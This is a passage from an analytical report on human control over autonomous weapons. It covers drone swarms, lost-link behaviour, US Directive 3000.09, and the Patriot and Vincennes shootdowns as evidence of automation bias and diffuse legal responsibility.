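A commander can deal with most of this by approving a corridor instead of a single line and letting the software choose any route within it. The warhead stays locked and the target search stays off until the munition reaches its search area. A detour outside the corridor needs an operator's approval. Likewise, the machine may make the other technical changes if they can't expose anyone to harm that the commander hasn't already assessed.

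### The scattered tank formation

Just Security's example of a scattered tank formation is harder to resolve. A brigade's drone swarm arrives 20 minutes after reconnaissance found the tanks. They have since dispersed to seek cover, and the swarm could now search for them one by one.

Whether the swarm would still be semi-autonomous depends on whether the tanks are still a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The US Department of Defense added a definition of that term to its directive in 2023. Scharre considers this the directive's most significant clarification, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion. But the definition describes the group when it is selected and doesn't specify how long the group lasts.

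Suppose the formation had ten tanks. A commander might let the swarm hunt them, arguing that they are still the ten tanks the operator selected. On this reading, the group is those ten tanks, wherever they go, and the swarm remains semi-autonomous. That is reasonable if reconnaissance drones have tracked every tank continuously and sent its position to the swarm. Otherwise, the swarm can recognise the model but not the individual tank, so it is searching for a type of target, which the definition doesn't count as a group.

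The commander's responsibility is also uncertain on this reading. The commander approved an attack on tanks in an open field, and one of them may now be beside a farmhouse. Just Security suggests that the search arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, even if the swarm stays within a set area. If the swarm then violated the law, it is unclear whether command responsibility would apply to the commander, because a drone can't commit a crime and the doctrine normally makes superiors answer for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish.

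A stricter commander would treat the group as gone once the formation broke up, so the swarm would have to stop or ask for instructions. Responsibility would then be clear, since the first commander answers for the original attack and whoever approves the new search answers for the search. But tank crews could defeat the attack by driving apart, which they would probably do anyway when they heard drones.

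The brigade could also allow the search but classify it as autonomous. It would no longer matter whether the tanks were a specific target group. The swarm would need a senior review, and the commander would have to assess every strike it could make in the search area, including strikes on tanks that were never in the formation. If the service had bought the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon, the brigade couldn't use it autonomously without specific approval.

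Where tracking has failed, this last classification best describes what the swarm is doing. Another enemy tank would usually be a lawful target too, so hitting the wrong one might break no law. The greater danger comes from the size of the search area, which grows with the square of the time since the tanks scattered. If tanks move across country at five metres a second and scattered five minutes before the swarm arrived, they could be anywhere in about 7 square km. If they scattered 20 minutes before, the area is about 113 square km. With two civilian vehicles per square km and a false match rate of one in 1,000, the chance of mistaking at least one civilian vehicle for a target rises from about 1.4% to 20%.

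The department faces a similar problem with "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. It classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Planners could apply that test to the swarm. An attack on a formation spotted 30 seconds earlier by reconnaissance would probably pass, but an attack on one that has had 20 minutes to disperse would not.

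Tanks often scatter under attack, so the commander can foresee that they might. In the ICRC's view, the commander must therefore take this into account before launch. The order should state how far the swarm may follow the tanks and whether it may continue without tracking. A commander who leaves these decisions to the software can't plausibly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

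If attackers learn during an attack that the target isn't a military objective, or that civilian harm would be excessive, the law requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if feasible. The ICRC defines "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Commanders must keep collecting information during an attack as far as they can, and instructions issued beforehand, even with excellent abort conditions, are not sufficient precautions on their own.

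The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so on its view the duty covers the whole flight. Suppose a munition has been circling for 40 minutes when a reconnaissance drone finds families sheltering in the wood where the tanks are hidden. An operator who can still communicate with the munition should suspend the attack while staff work out how many people are there, and cancel it if the harm would clearly be excessive. Suspending the attack uses some fuel and may lose the target, but it doesn't require a final judgment from someone who has just received a confusing report.

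If the link has failed, headquarters may know that a strike would be unlawful and have no way to call the munition off. The law requires only what is feasible, but some measures may still be possible. The brigade could fly a relay drone closer to restore contact, warn the families, hold back further launches or shoot down its own munition.

The ICRC applies the duty to take precautions to the choice of weapon as well as to what a crew can do after losing contact. Otherwise, a force could avoid the duty by buying munitions without radios. The duty may sometimes oblige a force to choose an autonomous weapon that an operator can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can reach. For a weapon that nobody can reach, the ICRC wants both the self-destruct or neutralising mechanism in its treaty proposals and a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. These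 features limit how long the danger lasts, but they can't prevent an unlawful strike before they activate.

### When the link fails

A former US rule, set out in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, such a weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule did not require the weapon to stop, so a drone could finish attacking a target its operator had chosen before the signal failed.

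The 2023 directive that replaced it doesn't contain this sentence. The change may matter little for a drone that is meant to choose new targets when its link fails, because the department now requires senior review of any weapon with an intended autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies. But that test depends on what the department intends. A drone that picked a new target because of a software fault would have broken the 2012 design rule. Under the 2023 text, it falls under the general duty to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming, and the general rule about breaking off. Scharre also notes that the department used to require its testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, and now requires only "sufficient confidence".

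Another change he identifies makes the link more important. The old directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from the senior review only if they were in the same place as the people they protected, who could shut them down by hand. The new one also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location. If an enemy jams the network, the operator loses the veto and nobody is there to shut the weapon down by hand.

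Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless an operator objects, jamming removes the objection. If it attacks only while it has a recent permission, which the operator renews every few minutes, jamming makes the permission lapse. The options after a lost link differ in what happens to civilians and in what the enemy gains by jamming:

| Response to a lost link | If the facts have changed | What the enemy gains by jamming |
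|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking and circle | No strike while the munition waits for contact | The target is safe while the jammer works |
| Return | No strike, and the crew can relaunch with new information | The attack ends, at least for now |
| Continue on pre-approved contingencies | The strike goes ahead unless the munition can sense the change | Nobody can call off the attack, but the target is still in danger |
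| Self-destruct | No strike, though debris may hurt people below | Each success costs the attacker a munition |

A force can combine these in sequence. Radio links often drop out briefly, so a munition that returned at every gap would achieve little. Suppose the link fails 12 times an hour, with gaps that vary randomly around an average of ten seconds. If the munition returns after 30 seconds without contact, it has about a 46% chance of turning back during the hour because of an ordinary gap. Waiting 60 seconds cuts that to about 3%, but the munition flies another 1.5 km in the extra half minute. It can avoid most of this trade-off by suspending its attack as soon as it loses contact and returning or destroying itself only after the longer wait.

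Continuing without a link is easiest to justify when the target can't move, the operator has already selected it and civilians are unlikely to arrive before the strike. Boardman and McNeish argue that people who exercise control in advance must account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies as well as technical ones. A contingency plan, or the advance control directive that Devitt proposes, might let a munition finish its dive on a marked radar but not search for another. Such a limit would largely reproduce the 2012 rule, which remains a sensible default even though it is no longer in the department's written policy.

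### Spiderweb and the V2U

Weapons already in use differ in how much they do without contact with an operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. Because the operator had just seen the target, there was little time for the situation to change before the strike.

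In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its radio signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and rank targets with a camera, and detonate on impact.

If that account is right, the operation fits the American semi-autonomous category fairly well. A row of parked aircraft is a discrete group that won't scatter before a drone reaches it, and the directive allows software to rank targets that an operator has selected. That would change if a drone that lost contact could fly on to aircraft outside the selected group. Spiderweb is good evidence of a way to prepare for jamming, but it is only weak evidence of how well the limits held, because Just Security's short description doesn't establish how many drones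 lost their signal or whether any changed target.

Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, in February 2025. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If that is accurate, it would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and losing its radio link would not affect its mission.

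The evidence for the V2U is weaker than that description suggests. The classification comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Russia, which has reasons to present Russian weapons as dangerous, though it may also have wreckage to examine. Hardware and software can show what a munition is able to do, but investigators would need the mission settings or flight records to establish what its crew allowed on a given flight, and whether a particular V2U chose a target nobody had selected. Analysts had the same difficulty with the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, whose manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out their strikes.

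The two cases still suggest that jamming gives both sides a reason to have the drone's onboard systems handle more of the attack. Ukraine could keep the choice of target with people partly because it was attacking airfields, which don't move. A force hunting vehicles would find this method less useful, since the vehicles may leave before the drone arrives.

### Reassessing control during an operation

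A commander who has enough control at launch may lose it half an hour later, even if the weapon works properly. Boardman and McNeish list this among the most important unsolved problems. Human control has to adjust when the environment or the command structure changes, or when an AI system adapts. They expect that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be hard, but necessary if people are to keep it.

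Suppose a munition has 30 minutes of flight left when jamming makes its link unreliable, a friendly company advances ahead of schedule, and shelling forces the battalion headquarters to hand over to a deputy at brigade. The operator now has less control over the munition, the map of friendly troops is wrong, and the deputy now in charge didn't set the limits and may not know the reasons for them. Any one of these changes might be manageable, but together they mean nobody can be sure the original approval still makes sense.

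If the deputy needs ten minutes to check the map and talk to a lawyer, but the munition will reach its search area in four, the munition should hold its attack until the deputy confirms or changes the mission. An onboard monitor can enforce the hold, but it can't reassess the mission.

Staff can shorten the work by writing down the assumptions behind an approval before launch and assigning someone to watch each one. For example, an intelligence officer might watch the northern road for refugees through a reconnaissance drone. If the officer sees refugees, the attack stops. It should also stop if the enemy shoots down the drone, because nobody would then know whether the road was clear.

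A long list of such assumptions can interrupt missions often. If there are six, each with an independent 5% chance of failing or appearing to fail during a flight, about a quarter of missions will stop at least once. Commanders under pressure may then start ignoring the warnings. Staff would do better to choose a few assumptions whose failure would make a strike unlawful or endanger their own troops, and to rehearse what happens when each one fails. That doesn't solve the problem Boardman and McNeish describe, since the most dangerous change may be one that nobody thought to list.

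### Groups of interacting systems

Groups of weapons are harder to reassess because a change in one affects the others, so good test results for each drone are not enough. Boardman and McNeish warn that interactions between AI systems and people are likely to produce complex, unanticipated behaviour. They recommend reassessing human control whenever a force combines separate systems, and monitoring the combination for undesired effects.

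Stopping a group of weapons is harder than stopping one. If each drone in a swarm of ten has a 95% chance of receiving a recall message, and reception is independent, the chance that all ten receive it is only 60%. Sending the message three times would raise that above 99% if each attempt were independent, but a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the others too.

The swarm's own software could make a partial recall worse. Suppose it reassigns the tasks of any drone that drops out, which is normally useful. If nine drones receive the recall and leave, a tenth that missed it would register them as lost and take over their targets. The recall would then have given that drone more to attack, even though every drone worked as programmed. Engineers could prevent this by making each drone pass on a recall before it leaves, and by preventing any drone that has lost contact from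 taking on new targets.

Testers can't check every such combination. A swarm of ten drones, each either in contact with headquarters or not, has 1,024 possible patterns of contact, and varying the terrain, the targets or the order in which the links fail multiplies the cases to test. The US Department of Defense requires testing to include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from interactions, but for a large swarm that analysis can only sample the possibilities.

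The ICRC goes further, concluding that complex swarms relying on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful anywhere. It argues that users can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects well enough to direct or limit them as the law requires. It is also concerned about swarms that attack people and can't recognise the wounded or those surrendering. Repeated strikes could kill everyone, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

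The ICRC's conclusion about indiscriminate weapons seems too broad to apply to every swarm. Commanders also rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, and a swarm that can't leave an empty stretch of sea has few ways to harm civilians, even if its drones interact unpredictably. The argument is much stronger for a swarm over a town, where an unexpected exchange between two drones could send a third into a street that nobody had assessed. A commander who can't predict how a swarm will behave needs tighter limits on the area, the time and the total number of strikes than any single drone in it would require.

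Control may also move entirely outside the weapon. Just Security expects individual weapons to become parts of a larger network, which would make definitions written for single weapon systems harder to apply. The American company Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step operations and offer commanders courses of action. Such software could also retask drones in flight, sending one that was approaching a radar to attack a fuel depot instead.

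The American definitions settle one part of this because, as Scharre points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. If planning software assigns a new target to a semi-autonomous drone and nobody approves it, no operator has selected that target. The drone and the software would together amount to an autonomous weapon, even if the drone was semi-autonomous when it took off. A review that examined only the drone would miss the software that chose the target.

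## Whether reserved decisions stay human in practice

Human control is only nominal when rules reserve a decision for a person who lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. Air defence provides the best evidence of how this happens, because armed forces have used highly automated systems for it since the 1980s and have investigated the worst mistakes in detail.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

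The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, where misidentification is much more likely.

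The army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper of trouble if the army kept relying on the mode. After the war, the army shortened operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. As the aircraft began its descent, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident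 to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the shootdown largely to earlier decisions and faults:

| Earlier decision or fault | Effect on the night |
|---|---|
| The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's | A descending Tornado matched them |
| The rules of engagement had weak safeguards against misclassification | The crew could fire on the system's label |
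| Training concentrated on generic threats | The crew had little practice in recognising false alarms |
| The battery deployed before its communications equipment arrived | The crew relied on a radio relay and couldn't see the wider air picture |
| Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes | The battery had one less way to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The Tornado's identification system could lose power without a cockpit warning | The aircrew didn't know they were failing to reply |
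| Planners set the return route without considering the Patriots' positions | The Tornado flew within the battery's reach |

The British account attributes the launch to the crew, so a person made the final decision. That person could have saved the aircraft by waiting, since the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and waiting would have seemed reckless to soldiers who believed a missile was about to hit them.

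Their trust was misplaced, and they could hardly have worked out why in a minute. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war, but only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system that mislabeled one friendly sortie in 5,000 as a missile would be right about 99.98% of those flights but would still raise about eight false alarms, so nearly half of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the system was very accurate would have no reason to expect this.

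Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check before any launch by having batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that bringing the launchers to ready would trigger a launch.

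The Defense Science Board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems and a "largely automatic" operating protocol, and called for more operator control. Hawley agreed about the protocol but doubted that giving operators more formal control would be enough. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and officials often claimed "positive human control" when they had little more than a person sitting at the console.

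As an immediate remedy, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required its own specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley concluded that the rule in effect took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at them.

### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

The navy gave its crews a different role with a similar machine, the Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Aegis can detect, classify and engage an incoming missile without human intervention. Montgomery (2019) describes in *Trust in the Machine* how crews program it before a deployment with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about an object's position, speed, height, type and identification signals. An invented example is "if an approaching object is flying below 100 metres at more than 250 metres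 a second and gives no friendly reply, treat it as a hostile missile". Crews should revise the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

The navy still normally requires a person to approve each engagement. A keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers, and officers regard lethal force as the captain's decision. Montgomery, a naval officer, interviewed Aegis operators and found that this caution came partly from distrust of the system, because the operators didn't fully understand how the statements interacted. Even 20 statements form 190 pairs, any of which might overlap or conflict, so an officer who loads a new statement can change what the ship will do in situations nobody considered.

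Having a human decide whether to fire did not prevent the cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, which its operators misread. One operator identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter after receiving a military identification code. The code may have come from another aircraft at the airfield, because the equipment kept interrogating the airfield unless an operator changed its range setting by hand.

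Another operator then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The senior air warfare officer passed this on without checking his own console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack that weekend, and the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

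The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute for the final decision. He was watching the gunboats on a large display that couldn't show altitude in real time. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads during combat. Ding also describes a reconstruction in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet landing on an aircraft carrier. Any crew member who asked for the old number would have got the jet's altitude.

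Montgomery thinks the passengers might have lived if the crew had relied on the machine. That is probably right about the altitude, but Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted when he reviewed the investigation. In an automatic mode, its doctrine statements would have determined whether it held fire. The airliner had left a shared civilian and military airfield, was flying towards the ship and didn't answer warnings. A broad enough rule would have classified it as hostile, much as the Patriot's criteria classified the Tornado.

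### Experiments on deference

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, an error psychologists call automation bias. The *Vincennes* crew neglected what their system showed them, which is related to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept computer advice. Accident reports can't show how common either problem is, because nobody investigates when a crew corrects the machine and no accident follows.

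Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for aversion to AI and automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

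The effort needed to overrule a system also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The task was far from combat, but the finding is directly relevant to weapon design. If an operator can accept a target with one button but must complete four steps to reject it, the design encourages acceptance.

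Officers may differ from the public, since they train to follow procedures and to question reports. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on a hypothetical targeting task, done with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The human analyst serves as a control, because a cadet who accepts bad advice from both sources is too trusting in general, and warnings about computers alone won't help. The study notes that little behavioural research on automation bias has used military settings.

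Even modest deference weakens a human check. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 classifications, and an operator who examines a classification properly catches eight mistakes in ten. Two mistakes get through if the operator examines everything, and six get through if the operator examines only half and accepts the rest, though the force would describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop.

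### How control becomes nominal

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew had a minute to read the display, check for identification, consider whether the label was wrong and launch early enough to survive. More time helps only if operators can use it to get new information. The crew might have used it to call another unit, but their communications were poor.

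An operator may also have to watch too many things. The captain of the *Vincennes* was dealing with two groups of gunboats, a jammed gun, a helicopter that had come under fire and an Iranian patrol plane, as well as the airliner. The same problem arises when one person supervises several drones. Suppose each drone sends the operator a doubtful target to check once every five minutes on average, and each check takes about 40 seconds. If the timing of the requests and the length of the checks vary randomly, requests from three drones wait about 27 seconds on average. With six drones the average wait is 160 seconds, and with seven it is over nine minutes. With eight, requests arrive faster than the operator can check them, so the operator has to start approving without checking, or let targets go.

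Automation also erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Hawley recounts that the general in charge of Patriot training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When a machine does the work, even conscientious operators are slower to notice a fault, and they get less practice at doing the work themselves.

Rare errors are also hard to learn from. If a system misclassifies one object in 5,000 and an operator sees 20 objects a shift, the operator would see an error about once every 250 shifts on average. Many Patriot operators changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Simulators can expose operators to more errors, though Hawley warns that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations where their intervention matters most. The army's own inquiry criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills", which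 had taught crews to complete procedures instead of questioning the result.

The way an interface presents data can settle much of a decision before the operator considers it. An operator who sees a symbol for an anti-radiation missile may respond differently from one who reads "descending object, no reply, type uncertain", even if both descriptions come from the same radar data. Software that recommends targets shapes the choice further. If it selects three vehicles out of 40, a commander may compare the three carefully without considering the other 37, or whether to attack at all. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that AI systems tend to be unable to answer "I don't know", and that people defer to them more under the pressure typical of war.

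Bode warns that a person placed at the end of such a process can be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. She and Tom Watts had argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that this had already happened in air defence. They said that decades of automation had reduced operators' part in individual targeting decisions, and that armed forces had come to accept this as normal. The Patriot is evidence for their view, but the navy's practice with Aegis shows that a force can choose to keep a larger role for people.

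In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University set out five levels of autonomy and try to identify where human judgment is lost. At the first level, AI organises data, and the danger is that people trust it too much. At the second, it ranks options and begins to frame the choice. At the third, supervisors tend to become passive monitors. At the fourth, people authorise missions in advance, and responsibility spreads across designers and commanders. At the fifth, nobody exercises judgment at the moment of action. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases.

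They recommend compulsory human checkpoints when an operation is about to escalate, outputs that operators can understand, and decision logs that investigators can audit. They did not test these measures experimentally, and the F-18 case shows how a checkpoint can fail. The standby order was a compulsory human step, but the officer still misunderstood what the next step would do. A better design would have displayed "ready means fire" on the control, or required a separate command to launch.

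### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's accident despite having had little control over what the system did. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

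After the F-18 shootdown, an army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. He never believed they knew they had engaged an F-18.

Ding found a similar pattern in the *Vincennes* investigation, which mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. These counts exaggerate the pattern, since an inquiry into events aboard a ship will naturally mention its captain. The investigation concluded that the captain had acted correctly on the information he had. The regional commander censured the senior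 air warfare officer for passing on unchecked reports, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn, leaving the operators unpunished.

A later naval accident, in 2017, fits the term better. The destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten sailors. Its touch-screen steering let several stations take control of different parts of the ship, and accident investigators concluded that this design made operator errors more likely. Other crews had been switching off the touch screens to avoid accidental turns. The navy dismissed the ship's senior officers but, according to Ding, did not hold to account the organisations responsible for the software.

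Operators aren't always blameless. The air warfare officer on the *Vincennes* could have glanced at his own console, and other officers had doubts. The captain of a nearby frigate with a less advanced radar judged that the aircraft was no threat. A fair inquiry would examine what each person, including the engineers, could have known and done. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents in which early design accounted for 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety.

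### Control by design, better training and machine speed

Deveraux, whose framework emphasises certified staffs and advance restrictions, could accept all this evidence and still hold that people control these weapons by designing and tasking them. People wrote the Patriot's classification criteria, chose its mode and sent it to Kuwait. His argument correctly rules out blaming the machine. But none of those people decided that the battery should fire on a British aircraft, and those who wrote the criteria didn't know where it would be or who would fly past. They controlled only a general rule, which the crew had to apply without knowing how broad it was.

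Control by design depends on designers knowing how crews will use a weapon, and they can also get this wrong. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a software timing error stopped a Patriot system from intercepting the missile. According to Ding, engineers already had a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

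That is a reason to involve operators earlier in development. Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which engineers fix the requirements first and users test the product near the end, when changes are expensive. His counterexample is the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its Air Force developers worked closely with users and adapted it within 12 hours when the number of flights overwhelmed it. The example is encouraging but limited, because it concerns a single operation and scheduling software rather than a weapon.

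Better training has had mixed results with the Patriot. After 2003 the army accepted that the system could be wrong, taught crews to question its classifications and included similar incidents in exercises, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley still saw the same kinds of mistake in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. His evidence suggests that training helps people deal with familiar errors but doesn't make them reliable at catching unfamiliar ones. Changes to displays may be more dependable because they help every crew, even a tired one. The *Vincennes* review recommended separating crucial information from other data and examining a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

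For some threats, no interface can give a person enough time to decide. Suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile 25 km away, approaching at 1 km a second, and its interceptors fly at the same speed. If the ship fires after five seconds, the interceptor meets the missile 10 km from the ship. If an officer takes ten more seconds to approve the launch, they meet at 5 km, and there may be no time for a second attempt if the first misses. Montgomery opens with a story about a fictional destroyer that sinks because its peacetime settings require an operator's permission.

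Hawley criticises the Patriot but agrees that defence against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. Operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. The Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports him. The system engaged all nine that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

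The same performance doesn't justify automatic fire at everything else on the radar. A person who can't approve each interception can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and what kinds of object it can fire at. Aegis doctrine statements already allow such limits. A ship could respond automatically to very fast, low objects from the open sea, while its captain kept the decision on anything resembling an aircraft. The Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so its crews had few ways to set such limits.

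A force must also decide how much delay to accept for human approval. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano call for immediate human evaluation and approval of targets, and argue that the delay allows better judgment. Their 2026 essay permits more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. The later position is more practical, but a force could describe almost any attack as urgent. An officer outside the battle should therefore decide in advance which threats count as urgent, using measured times for detection, checking and interception.

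### Who answers in law

When many people each make part of a decision, the state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or engineer made the mistake. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States argued that the ship had acted in self-defence, while the legal scholar David Linnan, whom Montgomery cites, called the shootdown "mistaken self-defence" that didn't excuse the use of force. The governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on that dispute, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

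Individual guilt is much harder to establish. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An engineer who sets broad criteria, a planner who overlooks a flight route and an operator who believes the display may all be careless without meeting that standard, and their mistakes can't be combined to prove one person's criminal intent. Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem, because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate.

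American service members can face a court martial for negligently failing in their duties, but such prosecutions work best against people with clearly assigned duties, often the operators and commanders closest to the event. A contractor's engineer isn't in that chain of command. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, largely because American law shields wartime combat activities from such suits.

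Annett and Giordano propose that designers, commanders and field supervisors share oversight, and that investigators have access to an archive of system outputs and human inputs. The archive would help establish who chose a setting and what that person knew, but it wouldn't give anyone a legal duty to notice that several individually acceptable settings were dangerous together.

In the Tornado case, somebody needed to check the Patriot's classification criteria against Iraq's actual missiles, the missing communications equipment and the routes of returning aircraft. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. A force could go further by requiring one named officer to approve or refuse the criteria, communications and routes together before a battery switches to automatic mode. An inquiry could then examine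 that officer's decision as well as what the crew did in the last minute before firing.

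## How governments redraw the division

An armed force can move a decision from a person to a machine without changing the weapon, because often only a written procedure keeps that decision with the person. Departmental policies, laws, suppliers' contracts and possibly, in future, a treaty sit above the procedures. They all differ in who can change them, how quickly, and who finds out about the change.

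### The same drone in two categories

Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under one human operator. Its Altius 600 and 700 drones run on Lattice, the company's AI platform. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop" who can step in if something goes wrong, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would be semi-autonomous only if an operator approved each engagement, the stricter procedure that Anduril's chief executive described in 2023.

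There is little public evidence about the Altius, and most of it comes from marketing and an interview with the head of Anduril, which sells it. Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. But for any drone whose software can already carry out the whole attack, removing the approval step takes an order and perhaps a change of setting.

Forces will have reasons to remove the operator's approval. When jamming cuts the link, the operator can't approve an attack, and a commander whose drones could finish it unaided will want to let them. American policy bars commanders from allowing this without specific approval, but it doesn't stop the operator's role from shrinking. An operator who used to approve one lorry after watching it for 30 seconds might later approve a column of ten after watching for five. That would be half a second per lorry, and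 the drone would still be semi-autonomous because a person had selected the group.

According to Just Security, there are no known reports that American forces have deployed an offensive autonomous weapon, though the department has not directly ruled it out. Some projects could later produce one, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

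The US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and set up the senior review, but it did not ban these weapons.

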